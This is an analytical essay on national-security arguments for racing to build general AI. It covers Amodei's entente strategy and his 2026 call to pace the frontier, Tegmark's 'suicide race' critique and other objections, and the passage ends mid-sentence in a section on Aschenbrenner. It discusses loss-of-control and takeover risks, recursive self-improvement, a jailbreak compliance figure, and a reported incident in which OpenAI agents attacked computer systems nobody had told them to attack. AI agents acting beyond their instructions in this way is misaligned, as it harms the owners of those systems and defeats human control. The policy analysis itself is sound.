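# National-security arguments for building general AI first

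## The claim that security requires building general AI first

Since about 2017, technology executives, policy analysts and some government officials have argued that the security of the United States and its allies depends on building general AI before a hostile state does, and by that they nearly always mean China. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is roughly a system that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI and use it to secure military superiority. A month later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of the argument, Katzke and Futerman (2024)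 took this recommendation as a sign that the view was gaining influence, though they thought it had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy.

### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and general AI

A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks, such as steering an interceptor into an incoming missile during the last seconds of flight. A general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, handles many kinds of task. An intelligence officer can use one model to translate an intercepted message, compare it with a thousand others and write code to search for more like it.

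General AI is harder to define. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, and able to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the system can automate most of the tasks people perform. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a financial test, $100 billion in profits.

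Katzke and Futerman built their analysis around superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work, because it gives the clearest case for a decisive military edge. A country might benefit from general AI just by spreading it through its economy, even if it didn't build the first one.

Older writing on AI and security mostly contrasted narrow systems, which existed, with general AI, which did not, so anything a narrow system could not do counted in favour of building general AI. That inference no longer works, because capable general-purpose models now fall between the two. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe the boundary as blurring as more general systems take over specialised functions. If a model already on sale gives a government some protection, that protection is not by itself a reason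 to race to build something more capable. A supporter of racing can answer that attackers' models will improve too, so today's protection will weaken. That may well be right, but it is a claim about keeping pace with a rival, and it needs evidence about the rival.

### The five premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rebuild the case for racing from four assumptions: general AI is feasible soon, whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who that is, and somebody else is racing. Their version takes for granted that the winner can control the system, and it leaves out the question of substitutes. With those made explicit, the argument has five premises:

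1. General AI would shift the balance of power between states.
2. A hostile state will build it soon if democracies do not.
3. Being first gives an advantage that lasts, or one that the leader can use before it fades.
4. The leader can control what it builds.
5. Nothing cheaper or safer gives the same protection.

Amadori and colleagues call the outlook behind this argument the "dominance doctrine". They contrast it with two others. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" agree about how powerful the technology will be but expect humanity to lose control of it. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military order.

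Proponents argue that general AI would shift power by supplying labour. If it can do most cognitive work, large numbers of copies can speed up research and industry, and the resulting economic and technological lead becomes a military one. According to Amadori and colleagues, proponents expect this to bring coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defences good enough to undo mutual nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early dissent from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, likewise expect national power to come from applying AI to thousands of ordinary tasks, perhaps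 more slowly than enthusiasts claim. If they are right, governments still have good reasons to invest in AI, but there is no finish line to reach first, just as there is no race for GDP, a comparison made by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

The urgency comes from the claim about a hostile state, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two states scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do; a state that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing scores higher whatever the other state does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. The numbers only illustrate an ordering of outcomes, which Katzke and Futerman dispute. They think a race carries such risks of war and loss of control that an informed state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. A state with that preference races only if it expects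 its rival to, so it most needs a way to check what the rival is doing.

If no rival is racing to build general AI, the urgency disappears, and a country that races anyway may provoke the contest it feared. American experts have misjudged a rival before. In the late 1950s, leading figures were convinced that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, but this "missile gap" did not exist (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

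Proponents usually argue that being first would matter for long because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. On this view, even a small lead keeps widening once the process starts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that dominance may require a wide lead, and that a rival who follows closely never falls that far behind. If AI passes through numbered capability levels, the racing argument tends to assume some level N whose holder can dominate everyone still at N−1, but dominance may instead take something like level 30 against level 15. A rival can also steal the model or attack the data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at two or three on a five-step scale of security, where only the top step withstands the best-resourced state attackers. The more convincing the promise of dominance, the more reason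 a rival has to attack the data centres.

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories stay close only through their talent, loopholes in export controls (the legal limits on selling China advanced chips) and large-scale copying from American models, so tighter policy would widen the gap. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that a lead would bring security, arguing that the pursuit of dominance gives adversaries new vulnerabilities to exploit. If the lead doesn't last and comes too late to be useful, the winner gains only a few months of superior technology.

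The argument is weakest on control, because its own premises count against it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they observe that a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. They add that a decisive edge requires capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when control should be hardest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI, unlike any earlier weapon, will probably have goals of its own. Even if the AI were obedient, whoever commanded it would hold unprecedented power at home as well as abroad.

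Supporters answer that progress at the frontier makes safety research possible, because researchers need capable models to study and can also use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant some of this, but point out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers get better tools sooner but have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

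The premise that general AI has no substitute gets the least attention. If something cheaper or safer gives the same protection, a government has no reason to race, even if general AI would be as powerful as claimed. Katzke and Futerman suggest that several superhuman narrow systems might together bring economic benefits similar to those of general AI, and that a country can pursue a broad technological lead without racing to superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks, as an open research question, which safer uses of AI would give a strategic advantage. That question has to be answered separately for each benefit, because missile defence and protection against disease, for example, have little in common technically.

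### Three questions for each defensive benefit

A defensive benefit is a specific protection that general AI is supposed to provide, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. Three questions show how much of it really depends on general AI, and on having it first:

- Must the system that does the defending be general?
- Must a general system have helped to make it?
- Must democracies have it before their rivals?

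A narrow system can guide a missile interceptor. The guidance software reads sensor data, estimates where the incoming missile will be and keeps correcting the interceptor's course. The ability to draft reports or plan a campaign would not help in the last seconds of flight, so the defending system does not need to be general.

The interceptor's makers did not need general AI either, since engineers have written guidance software for decades. A general-purpose model that drafts and tests code may help them work faster, but such models already exist. General AI could conceivably add more, such as by inventing a sensor that distinguishes warheads from decoys. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to build general AI, accept that general systems could advance narrow military AI by speeding up science as a whole. An argument for general AI based on its use in research and design is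 therefore much harder to dismiss than one based on its use in the interceptor itself.

An interceptor stops a missile whether or not the attacker has interceptors, so the defence has to arrive before the weapon it must stop, not necessarily before the rival's defence. Being behind would matter a great deal if a rival used general AI to design a missile that existing guidance could not follow. Someone who argues for racing on this ground has to show that such a missile is likely and that only general AI could counter it.

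### How the argument reached Washington

The United States entered a race of this kind in the 1980s, before the term AGI appeared in 1997. The Reagan administration launched the Strategic Computing Initiative because it hoped for new military capabilities and feared Japanese dominance in AI. The initiative spent a billion dollars and, according to the AI Now Institute, failed to meet even its own goals.

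The modern argument took its central idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority large enough for complete world domination. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to American chip policy, notes that Bostrom was not writing about rivalry between great powers.

That rivalry entered the debate in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". The same year Amodei, later a prominent advocate of an American lead, warned that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of race rhetoric but granted that it reflected real shifts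 in strategy. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) still called the arms-race narrative a mistaken view of the risks.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through a 2018 defence bill. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). It wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

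The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) did not call for a race to general AI. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* rejects the comparison with the space race to the moon. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* describes AI as a "constellation of technologies" that depends on talent, data, hardware and integration. It says existing systems had "narrow and deep competencies" and treats more general AI as one research frontier among several. The commission gave official backing to the claims that AI shifts power and that China is a serious competitor, but it did not claim that a single invention would decide the competition.

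The step to general AI came over the next few years, in part through the same people. Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) hired former commission staff, and in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) recall that many on their team had tracked the subject since working for the commission. By January 2025, SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) was describing an "intense" US–China competition for AGI. AI safety researchers also became more willing to discuss AGI in Washington. Mark Beall recalls in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that many of them once thought it dangerous even to mention AGI there, because doing so might speed up the risks they worried about.

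Who persuaded whom is disputed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the fullest account of industry promotion. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in government money so OpenAI could keep up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on American firms would let Chinese ones pull ahead. Defence contractors made similar appeals for Pentagon spending and won large contracts. Transformer also traces influence through think tanks. Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who helped to shape the October 2022 chip controls, had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded the center. The article discloses that the same foundation, since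 renamed, is Transformer's main funder. According to the article, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance.

Other accounts give officials more credit for their own judgement. He and Heeks, reviewing the literature on an "AI cold war", find that state actors and policy pundits drove the framing largely because they saw AI's dual uses as a matter of national security, though they also report the critics' charge that it serves technology firms and defence contractors. A writer in War on the Rocks cautions against dismissing the race camp over its conflicts of interest, since officials such as Buchanan joined it on the strength of their technical assessments and their wariness of a secretive Chinese Communist Party. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser,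 assembled an exercise on how a US–China AI arms race might unfold, possibly including the arrival of AGI, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*

The two accounts are compatible. Altman's 2017 pitch is good evidence that a company tried to sell the race, but poor evidence that it succeeded, because one official concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Sullivan's recollections also give some support to both accounts. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, Sullivan described meeting the heads of all the leading AI laboratories, as well as sceptical technologists, investors and academics, and said that demonstrations of the models had been impressive. Sullivan therefore sought advice widely, though the companies were prominent among those consulted. Sullivan also did not adopt every belief of the companies' boldest allies. Sullivan treated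 the early arrival of AGI as a possibility to plan for, not a certainty, and expected "intensive competing" with China but no end state in which one side simply wins.

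## Amodei's entente strategy and its revision in 2026

Amodei described his "entente strategy" in October 2024 in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and economic growth. By "powerful AI" he means roughly what others call general AI, or something beyond it, and he has compared it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He has restated his position several times since. In the latest version, from November 2026, he asks AI companies, including his own, to slow down, but still holds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

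### The strategy of October 2024

Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies secures its own supply of chips and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. Meanwhile, it scales up training to build more capable models as fast as it can. It uses the resulting advantage, which Amodei thought might be only temporary, to achieve "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits, which the coalition offers to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its promotion of democracy, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s under Atoms for Peace. The remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. At best, Amodei wrote, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper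 hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, attacked the strategy the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which quoted the passage at length. According to Tegmark, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also called the strategy "entente", though he named no RAND publication. He wrote that others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

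Governments could take several of these steps without general AI. Securing a supply of chips requires factories, money and agreements with the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Denying chips to a rival requires export laws and people to enforce them, and the United States already restricts sales to China. To attract members, the coalition could offer existing general-purpose models and the chips to run them. General AI would make the offer much more attractive, especially if countries could get it nowhere else.

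Military superiority is harder to get this way. Better chips and drones can give a coalition an ordinary military edge, but the United States has had an edge over most rivals for decades and they have kept competing. In Amodei's strategy, adversaries give up because they face a "superior foe", and to become one the coalition would need AI that upsets the balance of power as proponents expect general AI to do. Scaling quickly, a phrase Tegmark called "nerd-code" for racing to build AGI, serves the same end. The strategy therefore depends on general AI much more to fulfil its promise of ending the rivalry than to protect the coalition in the meantime.

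The entente strategy also requires a temporary advantage to become a lasting one. In a January 2025 essay defending export controls after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, Amodei suggested that recursive self-improvement might make the advantage last. By September 2026, he was treating the same process as a reason to slow down.

### Tegmark's "suicide race" and tool AI

Tegmark agreed with Amodei about how powerful general AI would be, but doubted that whoever built it first could control it. He expected the entente strategy to make China race too, and both sides to neglect safety in order to win. He called this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose heavily once either finishes, as opposed to an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. His main reason was that researchers were closer to building general AI than to learning how to control it.

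Tegmark pointed out that forecasts of general AI had moved from decades away to within a few years, while the control problem had turned out harder than many researchers expected. Companies had mostly trained their chatbots not to say harmful things, which is different from giving them harmless goals. He also expected the first general AI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and thought that research on controlling such hybrids had hardly begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. If a company claimed to be hiding its plan from competitors, he would assume it was lying, because even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner's system is under control.

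As Tegmark noted, Amodei and other advocates of the entente accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that they will not lose control of theirs. Whether the race is suicidal therefore depends on how well safety research goes, and in 2024 both sides had little more than informed judgement with which to predict that.

As an alternative, Tegmark proposed tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His examples included self-driving cars, medical research and today's military AI, which he counted because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and allow every tool that met them. A company that wanted to build general AI would have to offer a quantitative guarantee comparable to the one regulators require for jet engines, whose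 failure rate, by Tegmark's figures, must stay below 0.0001% per hour. Since no company could do so yet, general AI would have to wait, possibly for a couple of decades. Tegmark thought this a small sacrifice because, for now, general AI would add little to what tools could deliver. He did not estimate the difference, and most of his examples were civilian.

His plan relies on self-interest to get China to cooperate. The United States and China would each adopt standards to protect themselves from their own companies, then align those standards and press other countries to follow. But a government has this motive only if its leaders doubt that their own engineers can control general AI. Leaders who trust their engineers, or who fear their rival more than an accident, will still want to build it.

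Some commenters on the post thought "tool" was the wrong word, because people usually think of a tool as something that does not act on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition includes an autonomous agent as long as someone can control it. One commenter concluded that the proposal amounted to building AI safely, without enough detail to act on. Another warned that a person could ask a perfectly obedient assistant to write the code for a dangerous system. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones, and that companies should have to demonstrate safety, as drug makers do.

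This definition of tool AI covers more than narrow systems. A general-purpose model would qualify if its makers could show that it stays under control, so Tegmark's proposal would not limit a country to systems like those for missile guidance and protein prediction. But if regulators held AI to a standard close to the one for jet engines, they might have to exclude many of today's leading models too.

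Other readers compared the danger of losing control with the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. One suspected that Amodei put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75%, well above the 5 to 25% that the same reader attributed to him for an AI catastrophe. Someone with those beliefs could take the danger of losing control seriously and still favour racing. Another reader pointed out that humans can only impose a permanent dictatorship if they keep control of AI, so the two risks are connected:

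P(authoritarian rule) = P(humans keep control) × P(authoritarian rule, given that they do)

Suppose everyone agrees that authoritarian rule has a 50% chance if humans keep control of AI. If humans have an 80% chance of keeping control, the overall chance of authoritarian rule is 40% and the chance of losing control is 20%. If humans have only a 20% chance of keeping control, the figures are 10% and 80%. Two people can therefore agree about how likely dictatorship is if humans keep control, and still disagree about racing because they disagree about how likely humans are to keep it. Tegmark answered that even someone who feared dictatorship far more than extinction should not want either country to build general AI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He suggested that both countries could build tool AI instead, and that nuclear weapons would continue to deter each from trying to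 conquer the other.

### From building fast to keeping a lead

In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay about AI's dangers, including biological weapons, swarms of armed drones and a worldwide dictatorship able to watch everyone. He still wanted democracies to use AI to defend themselves against autocracies, but he now said they should not use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home and should be extremely careful with fully autonomous weapons. A ban on domestic surveillance does little to weaken a democracy in a contest with China, because spying on its own citizens does not stop an invasion. Caution about autonomous weapons could weaken it more if China showed no similar restraint.

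Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took Amodei's essay as a renewed commitment to racing, since Amodei ruled out most attempts to restrain development because others would go ahead regardless. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought that describing the situation so adversarially would make good outcomes less likely.

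Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, sets out the company's own position and describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China doesn't get the capabilities American laboratories release that year until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic estimated that the American lead in May 2026 was "at least several months" but called such estimates uncertain. Even on a generous reading, the better future requires a considerably longer lead than the United States had.

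The company divided the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning which countries develop the most capable models
- domestic adoption across business and government
- global distribution of chips, data centres and models
- resilience, meaning political stability while AI changes the economy

Anthropic called intelligence the most important front but added that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. It also wrote that the word "race" falsely implies a finish line after which one side has won. This view differs greatly from the "eternal 1991", because without a finish line the coalition has to keep renewing its lead, and being first decides little by itself. In the worse future Anthropic described, democracies have no security advantage from AI even though they developed it first.

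Anthropic also argued that a close race makes AI less safe, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. In its view, a long lead would ease that pressure and make safety talks with Beijing more productive. Tegmark had blamed the same neglect of safety on the attempt to get ahead. Both could be right, because companies may feel the most pressure while they are trying to gain a lead, and relax only once it is secure. In that case, the pressure would continue for as long as the rival kept catching up.

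Anthropic argued that Chinese leadership in AI would be less safe, citing figures on current practice. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body that tests models, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures are good evidence about misuse but weaker evidence about whether a Chinese laboratory would lose control of a much more capable system.

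Anthropic wanted the American government to close loopholes in the chip controls, stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and promote American AI abroad. It did not ask for a programme to build more capable models faster. American companies were by then expected to keep "scaling quickly" anyway, and Anthropic directed its policy effort at holding China back.

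Anthropic argued that a lead in models might matter militarily. A government that controls a new capability, such as better coordination of drone swarms, can deploy it within weeks, the company said, and advanced models will speed up research on semiconductors, materials and biotechnology. Claude Mythos Preview can find and combine software flaws on its own. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic argued, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before American defenders had anything similar.

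In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse before an army fells his forest. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Amodei treated the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of AI-powered tyranny. He still imagined international cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that used supply chains and export controls to separate itself from autocracies. The Decoder called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

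### The call to pace the frontier

That same month, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when necessary, a week after Anthropic had made a similar statement (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). Employees of the leading companies followed on 28 July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They numbered 1,171 at an early count and 1,324 by the time Willison, a software developer and blogger, wrote about the statement.

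The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter wanted the means to carry out a slowdown, because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown straight away. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, as did Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's endorsement of it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

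In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. They did little damage, but the incident convinced Amodei that more capable agents could cause a catastrophe.

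Amodei thought a 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought models were now capable enough to study, and that an extra year or two before they reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

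1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

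Pacing allows training to continue. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that Amodei prefers capability checkpoints. For example, a developer whose model can escape common test environments would need to certify certain safety properties before releasing it. Amodei also considered four possible agreements with China, in order of increasing difficulty. He thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, but expected joint testing before release to be hard to enforce. He thought a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Soviet-American SALT treaties on nuclear arms, was at the edge of what was possible, and that a full pause was unlikely any time soon.

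According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal within a day. But two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the industry's chips, had come out against slowing down.

Amodei keeps part of the entente strategy by arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his argument that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore wanted to sell China no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres, distillation and theft of models. He believed this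 could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, when AI would matter most to geopolitics.

At the end of November, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks, submit to independent testing and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

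### Whether the last position fits the first

Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead, as he did in 2024, and still supports the most practical part of that strategy, denying chips to adversaries. But he has changed his mind about "scaling quickly", which was part of the original strategy, and in 2026 he argues that developers are moving too fast to manage the risks. He can defend this change as a response to new facts, since by the summer of 2026 AI was speeding up its own development, which it was not yet doing in 2024. He has also become more willing to bargain with China while it remains a rival. In 2024 he wanted adversaries to give up competing and accept the coalition's terms. His model in 2026 is the SALT talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated while both kept their weapons.

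In 2024 the lead was meant to give the coalition military superiority. In 2026 it is also meant to allow time for safety work, but the months spent on that work shrink the lead. Suppose the coalition starts 18 months ahead and spends 12 extra months on safety while its rival continues at full speed. It would end up six months ahead, near the close race that Anthropic warned about in May 2026. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would use up most or all of a 12 to 24 month lead, and in May 2026 Anthropic could claim a lead of only several months.

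This arithmetic is too pessimistic if China slows down as well. Export controls or an agreement might bring that about. *America First*, an essay on the newsletter platform Substack, suggests that slowing American laboratories would also slow open models from other countries, if those models owe much of their progress to American ones. The essay acknowledges that this is speculative, though it fits Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories stay close partly by distillation. The essay adds that companies could slow their releases of new capabilities more than their internal development. That might preserve the lead, but it would not address Amodei's main worry, because recursive self-improvement takes place inside the companies.

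Amodei also wants to keep Anthropic in front because of what he calls the "race to the top". When a leading company adopts a good safety practice, competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. In Part 2 he admits that this works better for the leader and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead the race to the top. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's safety practices are "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's answer to the China objection, that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, such as the three export-control bills Amodei supports.

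### Objections from both sides

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A lead matters militarily when it creates a specific difference, such as the ability to attack infrastructure with methods that the other side cannot detect or counter. Even then, the leader has to deploy the capability at scale before the next model cancels the advantage. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units, which a better model does not supply by itself. The Cairo Review similarly complained that American policy after 2021 came to rest on the assumption that reaching AGI first would bring China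 "unspecified advantages".

Anthropic answers part of this with its four fronts, which separate the quality of models from their use. Its example of a model that finds software flaws is the kind of specific difference Bauschard asks for. But neither the four fronts nor the example shows how a lead of 12 to 24 months would produce the "powerful deterrent to aggression" that Anthropic expects from an overwhelming advantage, or how China would get from slightly better models to dominating democracies with drones.

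Bauschard also objects that Amodei warns AI may escape its makers when he discusses safety, but treats the same systems as obedient instruments of the state when he discusses China. The quoted passage allows for both possibilities: Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks and considers what follows if they avoid them. Bauschard raises a stronger objection by asking how China would respond to an overwhelming American lead. Leaders in Beijing who expected to fall permanently behind might act against Taiwan or disrupt American projects before it was too late.

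Other critics think Amodei has conceded too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else downloads, modifies and builds on. Leavy thinks the plan endangers both routes. Inspections and checkpoints depend on a company controlling its model and being able to withdraw it, which is impossible once anyone can download it. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, by Leavy's figures. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on such models. But Anthropic's own list of fronts includes global distribution, so it cannot dismiss Leavy's concern.

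On superintelligence, Amodei's limit is a direct reply to Leavy, since companies that slow down by less than their lead stay in front. But the lead is hard to measure. If American companies believe they are eight months ahead when they are only four, and slow down by six, they fall two months behind. A cautious government would slow down by much less than the estimated lead, which leaves even less time for safety.

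The reaction in China was hostile for other reasons. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down (Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). Anthropic answers that a lead gives the United States leverage in negotiations. Rivalry does not rule out all cooperation, since the two governments agreed that September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. However, China gives up very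 little by agreeing to a hotline, compared with accepting a speed limit that would preserve its disadvantage.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Some American critics also distrust the company's position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown that binds every company can help the leader stay ahead. That is a good reason to let someone outside the industry decide on a slowdown, and Amodei's proposals for legislation in November went some way towards this, but the possible advantage to Anthropic is not evidence that the risks are smaller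 than he says.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues on safety grounds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the lead is far too short for what Amodei wants to do with it. The group thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. In the group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and keeping it up throughout would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

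Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing to China. In that case Lifland would accept the same limit as Amodei.

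## Proposals for an American state project to build superintelligence

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that the American government would take charge of building the most capable models by 2027 or 2028, through a programme he called "the Project". He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought nothing else would be safe. Amodei and most of his critics assume that private companies will go on building these models. Like the entente strategy, which Amodei described four months later, the essay has a coalition of democracies share AI's benefits with countries that accept its terms. Aschenbrenner explained in much more detail than Amodei how a lead in AI would turn into military power.

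### From automated research to military dominance

The argument starts with AI research, because an AI system can do that work without a laboratory or a robot. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner says the job consists of reading papers, thinking of experiments, coding them and interpreting the results. He estimated that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred a leading company had at the time. Algorithms were improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, so every two years a company needed a tenth of the computing power to get the same result. Ten years at that rate would bring a 100,000-fold improvement. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could achieve this in a year or less, and considered the estimate conservative because it assumes that a million times more research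 effort makes progress only ten times faster.

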